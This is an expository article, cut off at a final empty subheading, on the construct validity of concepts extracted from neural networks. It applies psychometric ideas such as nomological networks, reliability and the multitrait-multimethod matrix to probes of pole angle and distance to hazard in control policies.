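# Construct Validity of Machine-Extracted Concepts Used to Explain AI Decisions

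## What it means for an extracted concept to measure something

Researchers often explain a neural network's decision using *extracted concepts*. An extracted concept is a number computed from the network's internal activity, together with a human-readable label such as "dog", "distance to hazard" or "deception". Applying the label treats the number as a measurement of what the label names, and that measurement can be wrong. Psychologists met this problem early because they cannot observe a person's anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a given attribute.

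Suppose a small network balances a pole on a moving cart. At each moment, it receives a description of the cart and pole and outputs a push to the left or right. A researcher finds a unit whose activity rises as the pole leans to the right, labels it "pole angle", and explains a particular push by the unit's high value. The unit's *readout* is the number it returns for one input. The *construct* is the attribute that the label names, here the pole's angle.

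Accepting this explanation means accepting three claims. The first is that the readout tracks the angle, rising as the pole leans more and falling as it leans less. The second is that the readout is selective, following the angle itself rather than something correlated with it, such as the speed at which the pole is falling. The third is that the network uses the readout, so changing only that unit's value might have reversed the direction of the push.

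Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A unit may follow the angle perfectly without the later layers using it. Or the push may depend heavily on a unit that mixes angle with falling speed, so the network uses the unit but its label is inaccurate. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on language models, makes similar distinctions. An internal feature may predict the sentiment of a text, it may allow *steering* (changing the network's activity along some direction to see how its behaviour changes), or it may carry the model's own judgement of sentiment. According to the survey, each of these claims needs a different test.

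The label itself is also ambiguous. "Pole angle" could mean the pole's actual angle or the value recorded in the network's input, and the two would differ if the sensor were faulty. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) remarks that research on internal representations does not always distinguish the world from the data.

### How researchers extract concepts

Four methods supply most of the labelled quantities in explanations of AI decisions. The simplest is the *linear probe*. A researcher records the network's internal activity on many inputs whose labels are known, then trains a linear model to predict the label from that activity. The model's output is a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of unit activities for one input, and training sets the weights *w* and offset *b*. Some researchers allow the probe one or two hidden layers, but they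 keep it simple because a powerful enough probe could compute the label from information that the network never combined.

A *concept activation vector* is a direction in a network's activity that researchers take to represent a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) traces it to Kim and colleagues, who in 2018 adapted the linear probe from a network's output classes to any concept for which someone could collect examples and counterexamples. In a common variant that needs no trained classifier, researchers subtract the average activity on pictures without stripes from the average on pictures with stripes to get the "stripes" direction. A new picture's readout is how far its activity lies along that direction.

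In a *concept bottleneck model*, the model first predicts concepts that its designers have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then bases its decision only on those predictions. The claim that the decision uses these predictions is therefore easier to defend than the same claim about a probe's output. Whether the predictions measure the concepts they are named after remains open.

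A *sparse autoencoder* reverses the order used with a probe, where the researcher starts from a name and searches for a quantity. It is an auxiliary network, trained without concept labels, that rewrites internal activity as a few active units out of many. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate a given unit and guesses at a name for it. The survey of sparse autoencoders therefore treats a unit's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour, to test on fresh examples that should activate the unit and on hard examples that should not.

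For probes and concept vectors, the usual evidence is *decodability*, which is how accurately the readout predicts the concept's labels on held-out data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, describes decodability as a coarse, correlational finding. It shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but not whether the network's computation uses it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) raises a different objection, about selectivity. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Reviewers who liked the service tend to have liked the food too. Opinion of the food is then a *nuisance*, an attribute that is distinct from the construct but may be correlated with it. The probe's score can substantially reflect the nuisance and still predict every label correctly, so raising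 accuracy will not remove the nuisance.

### Validation without a perfect criterion

Psychologists of the early 1950s mostly validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. A test for selecting employees, for example, was good if it predicted job performance. This works when the criterion is what one cares about, but it fails when every available criterion is itself doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the example of checking a supposed sign of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings of the same trait. A psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and it isn't obvious why that rating should be the standard for judging the test.

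Cronbach and Meehl treated the interpretation of a score as a scientific hypothesis. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone can use this correlation to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if they offer it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that X measures something else, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined findings. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class, career aims or values. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, because ambition should be related to those things and anxiety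 need not be.

In this argument, "anxiety" gets its meaning from its relations to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of relations a *nomological network*, a system of laws that may link observable quantities to one another, constructs to observables, or constructs to other constructs. At least some of the laws must involve observables, or nothing could contradict the theory. Learning more about a construct means adding to its network or making the relations in it more definite.

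The pole's angle has an unusually exact network of this kind. A readout of the angle should change sign when the pole leans the other way, and its rate of change should match the speed of the fall. It should stay constant when an experimenter slides the cart along the track without tilting the pole, and it should remain accurate at angles larger than any in the probe's training data. Each prediction could fail. For example, a unit that tracked the falling speed instead of the angle would give the wrong reading if someone held the pole still at a steep angle.

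A feature's label determines which changes to the input should leave its readout unchanged. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out, the readout of a feature labelled as grammatical should stay the same when one word is replaced by another, while that of a feature labelled as representing a particular word need not. Researchers have to write these predictions down before testing the feature. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point using the example of aggressiveness. If one psychologist takes it to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid will convince the other that it is not.

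A readout may even measure the named concept better than the labels used to train it. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly matched touch but proved more regular (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading), and physicists later developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. People now trust thermometers over touch. Human annotators' labels for "dog" or "toxic" might be like touch, and a probe that disagrees with them might be right. But people trust thermometers because of evidence from melting points and gas pressures. Without a similar record, a probe's disagreement with its annotators is no reason to trust the probe over them.

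A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory of the construct is wrong, or the experiment was a bad one. Test developers will naturally prefer to blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allowed this if the developers then gathered new data for the revised theory. They were stricter with test users, who they said should not use a test when the evidence is essentially negative.

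They also avoided calling a test simply "valid", because validity comes in degrees and data usually only set limits to it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two scores share, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plausibly requires creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit on the variation that creativity explains. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of what the test reliably measures. When a unit in a neural network is labelled with a concept, the label alone doesn't give this kind of range.

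### Reliability

*Reliability* is the consistency of a readout when the measurement is repeated. For a person, this might mean taking the same test twice. A trained network will usually return the same number for the same input, so rerunning it reveals little. Researchers can learn more by retraining the probe on a different sample of data, or retraining the whole network from a different random starting point, and checking whether the new readout ranks the inputs in the same order as the old one.

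Poor reliability limits how valid a readout can be. A readout *X* is the sum of *τ*, its average over repetitions, and *E*, random error unrelated to anything else. The reliability *r* is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *τ*, or Var(*τ*)/Var(*X*). The correlation between *X* and any construct *C* equals the correlation between *τ* and *C* multiplied by √*r*, so it cannot exceed √*r*. With a reliability of 0.49, a readout whose average correlated perfectly with the pole angle would itself correlate with the angle at only 0.70. Random error affects an explanation of a single decision more than a summary of thousands, because it averages out over many decisions.

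High reliability is only weak evidence that a probe measures its intended concept. A probe that has picked up falling speed instead will pick it up again in a new sample if the same correlation holds there. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, describe what happens when a theory of measurement goes no further than reliability. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as their expected score on a particular test. If the true score is also the construct, every test perfectly measures a construct of its own. A deception probe would then measure its construct perfectly even if that construct were not deception.

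### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To get past this circle, a researcher needs a measurement of the same construct that could have given a different result. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale. They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Agreement between such different methods is called *convergent evidence*.

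On that scale, much of the agreement between extraction methods falls near the reliability end. A linear probe and a concept activation vector computed from the same labelled pictures and the same layer are open to nearly all the same errors. If every picture of a dog in the collection also contains grass, both will pick up the grass. A sparse autoencoder feature is somewhat more independent, because the autoencoder is trained without the labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes whether different extraction methods arrive at equivalent features from whether any of them recovers the true factors behind the data, and describes the first question as more tractable. Showing that the methods find equivalent features would still not show whether those features separate dogs from grass.

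Campbell and Fiske treated each test as a union of a trait and a method, because a score reflects both. A person's answers to a questionnaire, for example, reflect their personality and also their habits in answering questionnaires. Variation that comes from the measuring method is called *method variance*. Researchers can't separate it from variation in the trait if they measure only one trait or use only one method, so Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together.

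For the balancing network, the smallest possible matrix has two constructs (the pole's angle and the cart's position) and two methods (a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder). Each cell holds the correlation between its row's readout and its column's readout over the same inputs.

| | Angle, by probe | Position, by probe | Angle, by autoencoder | Position, by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, by probe | reliability | | | |
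| Position, by probe | different construct, same method | reliability | | |
| Angle, by autoencoder | same construct, different method | different construct, different method | reliability | |
| Position, by autoencoder | different construct, different method | same construct, different method | different construct, same method | reliability |

The cells running from top left to bottom right form the reliability diagonal. Campbell and Fiske called the cells that pair the same construct under different methods the validity diagonal, and they set four criteria for its values. First, they should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, each should exceed the correlations in its row and column where both construct and method differ, so the probe's angle should correlate more with the autoencoder's angle than with the autoencoder's position. Third, each should exceed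 the correlations between different constructs under the same method, so the probe's angle should correlate more with the autoencoder's angle than with the probe's position. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among the constructs should be similar whichever methods are used. If angle correlates more with speed than with position under one method, it should do so under the other.

Meeting the first requirement provides convergent evidence. Meeting the other three provides *discriminant evidence*, evidence that a readout does not track a different construct. In a valid set of measures, the reliabilities are therefore highest, followed by correlations between different methods of measuring the same construct, and then by all correlations between different constructs. If the tests are about equally reliable, stronger correlations between different constructs within one method than across methods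 indicate method variance.

Few of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske collected met the third requirement. In one study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst, both measured by activity in a running wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as well as each measure agreed with its own repetition (0.83 and 0.92). The wheel gave consistent results but hardly distinguished hunger from thirst. A comparison of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each tested with words and with pictures, came closer. Scores in words and pictures correlated at 0.61 for mechanical knowledge and 0.51 for electrical knowledge. Both figures were higher than the correlations in which subject and format differed (0.49 and 0.45), but lower than those between the two subjects within one format (0.63 for words and 0.64 for pictures). On its own, the 0.61 would have made the test look decent, which is why Campbell and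 Fiske considered single validity figures uninterpretable without the rest of the matrix.

Apparatus factors also affect studies of neural networks. In activation patching, researchers overwrite part of a network's activity during a run to see how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings that the results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the outcome. Matrices filled in for actual networks are still rare, though studies of control policies and explanation scores have produced some.

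### Holding the construct fixed

A matrix of plain correlations can mislead when the constructs are themselves correlated. In recordings of a falling pole, angle and speed rise together, so even a flawless readout of the angle will correlate with speed. *Decodability Is Not Validity* therefore requires that the score not depend on the other construct among inputs with the same target value. When the pole leans by ten degrees, for example, the average readout should be the same whether the pole is falling fast or slowly. Borsboom and colleagues find an equivalent rule in latent variable models, which explain several observed scores by one unobserved attribute. Under that rule, a test is biased if scores differ between groups of people who are equal on that attribute.

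Researchers can meet the condition by comparing inputs that already match on the target, or by making a *counterfactual edit*, a change meant to alter only one attribute of an input. Such edits are easy to make with simulated poles but hard with photographs and sentences. For example, turning praise of the service into a complaint may well change the tone of the whole review.

A weaker test is possible when only a single record of the rival exists. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict. The test requires the expected value of *L* to be larger for *Ỹ* than for *Y*, where *Y* is an acceptable proxy for the intended outcome, *Ỹ* is the outcome the algorithm should not predict, and *L* is the prediction error after adjusting the predictions to each outcome.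 For a university admissions model, the test established this difference for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure to establish the difference as inconclusive. Passing is also limited evidence, because the comparison is relative. A readout that was nine parts angle and one part speed would pass comfortably but would still mislead anyone who relied on it in the rare case where the pole is nearly upright and falling fast.

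All of these tests require somebody to have thought of the rival. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined statistical models that reduce the results of many language-model benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities. Psychologists use the same statistical models on people. When they were applied to language models, the dominant "capability" was largely a stand-in for the model's size. The established method had no check for size because human test-takers have no parameter count.

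### What validity is

Psychologists broadly agree that such evidence is useful but disagree about what it is evidence of. The dispute matters to anyone who labels a unit, because the rival accounts call for different research. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three of these accounts as foundations for testing what language models can do.

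On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a measure is valid to the extent that its relations to other measures match those the theory predicts. Someone who labels a unit "pole angle" should therefore list the predicted relations and report whether they held. Critics say that such a list never singles out one construct, because several attributes may satisfy the same loose set of correlations. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks of relations are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas it is easy to run another test on the same language model. This reply also applies to extracted concepts, since an experimenter can check a readout against a hundred other variables in an afternoon. It helps less when no theory predicts what those correlations should be.

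In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity depends on whether evidence justifies both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. In Messick's account, a measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a "dog" detector does if it responds only to snouts. It can also be too broad and include things outside the construct, as when a history test penalises slow readers. On this view, one readout can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. An engineer might reasonably use a rough "distance to hazard" unit to choose which recordings to watch, but not to trigger an emergency brake. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. Freiesleben objects that the account becomes so broad that it is hard to say where validity is established, and that it offers little help in working out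 what the construct is.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations may be signs of validity, but they do not constitute it. In the pole example, a researcher would test validity by tilting the pole and watching the readout. The definition does not require the readout to affect the push. Validity concerns whether the attribute affects the score, while the claim that the network uses a concept concerns whether the part of the network the score is read from affects the decision. Researchers who change a unit and see the behaviour change have evidence of an effect on the decision, but they can easily mistake this for proof that the unit's label is correct.

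Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, mainly because the causal account requires the attribute to exist, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute beyond behaving in certain ways. Research on networks' internal mechanisms might one day identify such attributes, but Freiesleben judges that its successes so far concern narrow matters, such as particular places or adding numbers.

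That objection applies to only some extracted concepts. Pole angle, the presence of a dog in a photograph and the colour of a bird's wing are attributes of the input or the surroundings. No one doubts that they exist, and an experimenter can vary many of them at will, so there is little reason to settle for matching correlations where a direct causal test is possible. "Deception" and "agreeableness" are supposed to be attributes of the model itself. Nobody can set their values from outside and observe the result, and whether the model has such attributes at all is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

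## Pole angle and distance to hazard in control policies

A *control policy* receives the state of a system many times a second and chooses an action each time. Policies that run in simulators are a good place to start testing concept labels, because the simulator stores the true value of every variable. If a researcher labels a unit "pole angle", anyone can compare the unit's activation with the true angle. Researchers can also put the simulator into any state, including states that the policy would never reach on its own.

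### The cart-pole task

The pole-balancing network described earlier was performing the *cart-pole task*, a standard test for control policies. In the common version, described in *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), the state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). At each time step, the policy pushes the cart to one side or the other and earns one point. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) gives the usual conditions for failure: the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart runs off the edge of the display.

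Other versions of the task allow a different range of pole angles. *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirtas, Tsampazis et al., 2024) uses a four-wheeled robot cart and allows 15 degrees of tilt and 39 centimetres of travel. In a "swing-up" version, the pole starts by hanging down, so its angle can take any value in a full circle. If a readout tracks the angle when the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical, that is little evidence that it would also do so when the pole is hanging.

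### Separating the angle from the push

A probe trained to find the pole's angle can also pick up some of the policy's action, which is easy to overlook. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) describes a learned policy that accelerates the cart towards the side on which the pole leans, and that also responds to the pole's angular speed. Such a policy usually pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans, so the angle and the action are correlated.

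An example shows how large the problem can be, using invented figures like all the worked examples in this section. Let *t* be the pole's angle and *u* the policy's preferred push, for instance the network's score for pushing right minus its score for pushing left. Both are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8 on the states the policy visits. Suppose a probe for the angle returns *s = t + 0.5u*.

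The variance of *s* is 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.05, so its standard deviation is 1.43. Its covariance with the angle is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and dividing by 1.43 gives a correlation of 0.98. Its covariance with the push is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which gives a correlation of 0.91. Most researchers would be pleased with the 0.98 for the angle, and the 0.91 for the push might not worry them, since even a perfect readout of the angle would correlate with the push at 0.80.

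If the researcher tests the same probe on states where *t* and *u* are uncorrelated but have the same variances as before, the variance of *s* falls to 1.25 and its standard deviation to 1.12. The correlation with the angle is 1/1.12 = 0.89, and the correlation with the push is 0.5/1.12 = 0.45. A perfect readout of the angle would have correlations of 1 and 0. The push therefore accounts for a fifth of the variance in this probe's output (0.45 squared), which the researcher had no reason to suspect from the earlier correlation of 0.98.

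This test is possible because the pole sometimes leans one way while swinging back fast. Suppose the policy's rule is *u = 0.8t + 0.6v*, where *v* is the standardised angular speed, uncorrelated with the angle on visited states. If the pole leans one unit to the right and is falling further at two units, the push is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, and the readout is also 2.0. If it has the same lean but is swinging back at two units, the push is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, because the policy is already braking the swing. The readout drops to 0.8 although the angle has not changed.

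A few such states are enough to expose the fault, but removing the correlation from a whole test set requires many. Under this rule, the angular speeds would have to be spread about twice as widely as in normal play and have a correlation of −0.62 with the angle. A recording of a competent policy is unlikely to have that distribution, so the researcher has to set the states by hand.

The confusion makes an explanation partly circular. If someone says that the policy pushed right because its "pole angle" unit was high, but the unit's value already includes the push, they are using the decision to explain itself. Steering would not reveal the mistake, since raising such a unit may well change the push.

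Published explanations sometimes leave unclear whether a unit represents the pole's angle or the policy's action. Kirtas and colleagues trained a small policy with only positive weights, to make it easier to interpret, and illustrated it by displaying its activity in two situations. The policy drives forwards as the pole falls forwards in one, and backwards as the pole falls backwards in the other. Because the angle and the action change together, the units that differ between the two displays could represent either.

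Two variables in the environment can be even harder to separate. In the video game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate at 0.996 during random play. A perfect readout of the paddle's height would therefore pass almost any accuracy test for "ball height". The difference mattered because agents trained on the normal game fell to the level of random play once the researchers made the opponent invisible.

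### Filling in the matrix

The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several constructs with several methods, can show how much of a readout comes from the extraction method itself, while checking one rival at a time can't. Suppose a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder each supply one readout for the pole's angle and another for the cart's position. Each readout is *aC + bM + e*, where *C* is the construct, *M* is a factor shared by all of a method's readouts, and *e* is random error. For the probe, *M* could be anything that raises both readouts together, such as how violently the cart is moving. *C*, *M* and the readout each have a variance of 1, and *e* makes up the rest of the readout's variance. The weights *a* and *b* are the construct *loading* and the method loading.

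Let the true angle and the true position correlate at 0.3, and let the two method factors be uncorrelated with each other and with the constructs. Then four expressions fill the whole matrix:

- Readouts of the same construct by different methods share only the construct, so they correlate at *a²*.
- Readouts of different constructs by the same method correlate at *0.3a² + b²*.
- Readouts that share neither construct nor method correlate at *0.3a²*.
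- Reliability is *a² + b²*, because repeating a measurement by the same method reproduces both the construct and the method factor.

With a construct loading of 0.8 and a method loading of 0.4, the matrix looks like this:

| | Angle, by probe | Position, by probe | Angle, by autoencoder | Position, by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, by probe | 0.80 | | | |
| Position, by probe | 0.35 | 0.80 | | |
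| Angle, by autoencoder | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.80 | |
| Position, by autoencoder | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

With a construct loading of 0.5 and a method loading of 0.7, it looks like this:

| | Angle, by probe | Position, by probe | Angle, by autoencoder | Position, by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, by probe | 0.74 | | | |
| Position, by probe | 0.57 | 0.74 | | |
| Angle, by autoencoder | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.74 | |
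| Position, by autoencoder | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

In the matrix with the higher construct loading, the two readouts of the angle agree at 0.64, well above the 0.35 between the probe's angle and the probe's position, so the readouts pass. In the other matrix, they fail because the probe's angle agrees more with the probe's position (0.57) than with the autoencoder's angle (0.25). These readouts reflect the method that produced them more than the concept they are labeled with. Their reliability is still 0.74, only slightly below the 0.80 in the first matrix, because reliability counts the method factor as consistent variation, and the method supplies 0.49 of the 0.74.

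Neither matrix can test Campbell and Fiske's last criterion, that the pattern of correlations among constructs should be similar under each method. With two constructs, each method has only one such correlation. Adding the two velocities would give six per method.

Whether the matrix test rejects poor readouts depends heavily on the assumption that the method factors are uncorrelated. Suppose that both methods learned from recordings of the same play and that their method factors correlate at 0.8. In the failing matrix, this adds 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.39 to every cell that compares the two methods. Agreement on the angle rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and the cells that share neither construct nor method rise from 0.08 to 0.47. The poor readouts then pass, because 0.64 exceeds both 0.57 and 0.47. A researcher could not detect the problem from the matrix alone, but could in a simulator, where the true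 values are known. The correlations between angle and position are far above the true value of 0.3, and each readout of the angle correlates with the true angle at only 0.5, its construct loading.

No published study appears to have filled in a full matrix of this kind for a control policy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks by correlating their rankings of models, but benchmarks test behaviour, not a network's internal representations. Studies of control mostly decode one variable at a time and compare the result with the simulator's record.

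### Physical variables decoded from trained networks

Much of this work concerns *world models*, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change after each action. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three of them (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on a pendulum, the swing-up version of cart-pole and a two-jointed arm. They trained some copies of the models on the true state and others on images. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions designed to cover a wide range of states, then trained small neural networks as probes on 80 per cent of the episodes and tested them on the rest. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so a probe that learned nothing useful would score about 100 per cent.

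Errors for positions and angles were between 0 and 7 per cent in most conditions. Errors for velocities were between 3 and 22 per cent and were considerably larger in the networks trained on images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so a network needs several images to estimate velocity.

Cutting the input of the cart-pole networks TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three images to one raised the velocity error from about 10 per cent to about 130 per cent. Supplying the true velocities reduced it to between 1 and 2 per cent. This is better evidence than a single accuracy figure, because the probe failed when the input no longer showed velocity. It is also discriminant evidence. One image still shows the pole's angle, so a probe that relied on the angle to estimate velocity would have continued to work.

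None of this shows that the networks used the velocity to choose actions. TD-MPC2's reward changed little when it received the true velocities. Separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered every variable perfectly, but the reward fell. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced LeWM, likewise reports that models whose internal activity revealed the physical state equally well differed in planning success.

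Decoding a variable from a network may not even show that the network learned it from training on the task. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) compares a network trained for a robot manipulation task with one trained only to classify photographs. Probes on the task-trained network had errors of 34 millimetres for the position of the robot's hand and 30 for the object. Probes on the photograph classifier had errors of 29 and 30 millimetres. Position is visible in the image, and general-purpose image features preserve it. A "pole angle" probe on an image-based policy needs the same comparison before anyone treats its accuracy as a finding about the policy.

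The opposite problem arises when developers train a network on the variables that they later decode. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports that a probe of its world model explained 87 per cent of the variation in the physical state on one task, compared with 74 per cent for LeWM. Because the model's training had used related physical quantities as targets, the paper treats the probe as a measure of decodability, not as independent validation.

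The choice of probe can also change the answer. On a task where an agent pushes a block, *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports that estimates of the block's angle from LeWM had a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle when the probe was linear and 0.989 when it was a small neural network. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares LeWM with a faster variant on the same task. LeWM gave the better estimate of the angle with linear probes, but the variant did with neural-network probes. A claim that one model represents the angle better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the probe.

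Angles are especially hard for linear probes to predict because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by predicting the sine and cosine separately and computing the angle from them. The problem hardly arises near the top of the swing, so a linear probe that works for balancing may fail for swing-up.

These probe comparisons fill in part of a matrix. They show how well two methods recover one construct, but not whether the estimate of the block's angle also varies with its location. The researchers had the outputs to check this and would only have needed to correlate them.

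### Restricted range

A policy that balances well keeps the pole close to vertical, so data from its own episodes are a poor test of how well a probe reads the angle. Suppose the probe's random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the true angles in the test data also have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the probe's output correlates with the true angle at 1/√2 = 0.71. If the researcher tilts the pole more widely, so that the angles have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the correlation rises to 5/√26 = 0.98, although the probe's error in degrees is the same. Psychologists call this effect *restriction of range*, and it is a reason to report errors in physical units alongside correlations.

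Errors in physical units still need to be compared with the range that matters for control. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trained a concept bottleneck policy to balance the pole from images by first predicting the four state variables. With 500 examples labelled by the simulator, the policy reached the maximum reward, with an average squared error of 0.02 across the four concepts. When the language model GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, the policy earned 6 per cent of the maximum.

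GPT-4o's squared error was 0.01 for both the cart's position and the pole's angle, which means a typical error of about 0.1 in each. That is small for the position, because the cart can move 2.4 units either way, but large for the angle, because 0.1 radians is almost 6 degrees and the pole's limit is 12 degrees (0.2095 radians). A labeller that always answered "upright" would have a squared error of about 0.015 if the angles were spread evenly between the limits, and less than 0.004 if they were spread evenly within 6 degrees of vertical. By that standard, GPT-4o was barely measuring the angle. Its velocity labels were also poor, with squared errors of 0.31 and 0.63, so the angle labels were probably not the only cause of the low reward.

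Restricted range can also hide an error. A mobile robot might have an internal readout labelled "distance to hazard" that is exact when the hazard is more than 1 metre away but returns 1 metre for anything closer. If the hazard is closer than 1 metre in 2 per cent of the states the robot visits, at an average distance of 0.5 metres, the average error is 0.5 metres in those states but only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 metres over all states. An engineer who saw only the overall average would think the readout was accurate to a centimetre, even though it cannot distinguish a hazard at arm's length from one touching the robot.

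Training a better policy makes the readout's errors near hazards harder to notice. A policy that seldom goes near hazards produces fewer close states, so the average error falls even though the readout hasn't improved. The readout is wrong in collisions and near misses, which are the events people most want explained. The remedy is to report the error separately for each band of distance and to place the robot near hazards deliberately.

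Several researchers collect test data away from the policy's usual states. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), probes failed to recover a task's hidden state from agents' networks in 106 cases. The experimenters repeated the probing on random play to check whether the probes had failed because trained agents visit some states far more than others. The failure remained in 102 cases, so uneven visits explained very few of them.

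### Rivals to distance

A readout that is accurate at every distance might still be measuring something else. It might track speed, because a cautious vehicle slows down as it approaches a hazard. It might also track braking, which corresponds to the push in the cart-pole task, or distance to the goal, if the training courses always put the hazard just before the goal. Time to collision is another possibility. At 3 metres from the hazard, a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second has three seconds left, and one moving at 10 metres per second has 0.3. That time might be more useful to a policy than the distance, but "distance to hazard" would be the wrong label for it.

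Each of these rival explanations suggests a test. The experimenter can park the vehicle 3 metres from the hazard and then drive it past at the same distance at several speeds, which separates distance from speed and time to collision. Placing the hazard close behind a vehicle that is pulling away separates distance from the need to brake. Moving the goal while leaving the hazard in place tests the last explanation. In every case, the readout should change only when the distance to the hazard does.

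With recorded driving, researchers have to edit the scene instead. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that either deletes a pedestrian from a scene or changes the lighting, then measures how far the policy's planned path moves. A policy that responds to the pedestrian should change its plan much more after the deletion than after the lighting change. Each test case combines a recorded frame with a chosen speed, so the vehicle's speed can stay the same when the pedestrian is removed. A separate object detector, used to check the edits, found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5 per cent after deletion and in 89.9 per cent after relighting. Relighting therefore hid some pedestrians from the detector, and a change of plan in those scenes would be hard to interpret. The test measures plans, not internal readouts, but the same pairs of scenes would suit a "distance to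 hazard" probe.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to look for predictions about other vehicles in the internal activity of driving policies. They trained the probes to predict which square of an 8-by-8 grid around the car a neighbouring vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They then subtracted the score of a similar probe trained on the raw input, to exclude information that was already easy to read there. The policies' activity added information beyond this baseline, but in near-collisions the prediction about the critical vehicle often came too late.

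When Jeon and colleagues replaced wrong predictions inside the network with correct ones, the car's planned path became safer. This is evidence that the policy's planning depends on the activity that the probes read. However, they measured the planned path with another probe, so the result also depends on that probe's validity. When they randomly removed other vehicles from simulated scenes, the policies often drove worse, although emptier roads should be easier. This suggests that some of the policies' responses to other vehicles had little to do with danger.

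*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failure directly instead of estimating distance to a hazard. It reads a driving policy's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map, and learns from cases where the policy failed. Such a monitor may give useful warnings, but the construct it measures is the likelihood that this particular policy will fail. Depending on the policy's skill, that likelihood can be low close to a hazard or high on an empty road.

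### Choosing concepts that the decision needs

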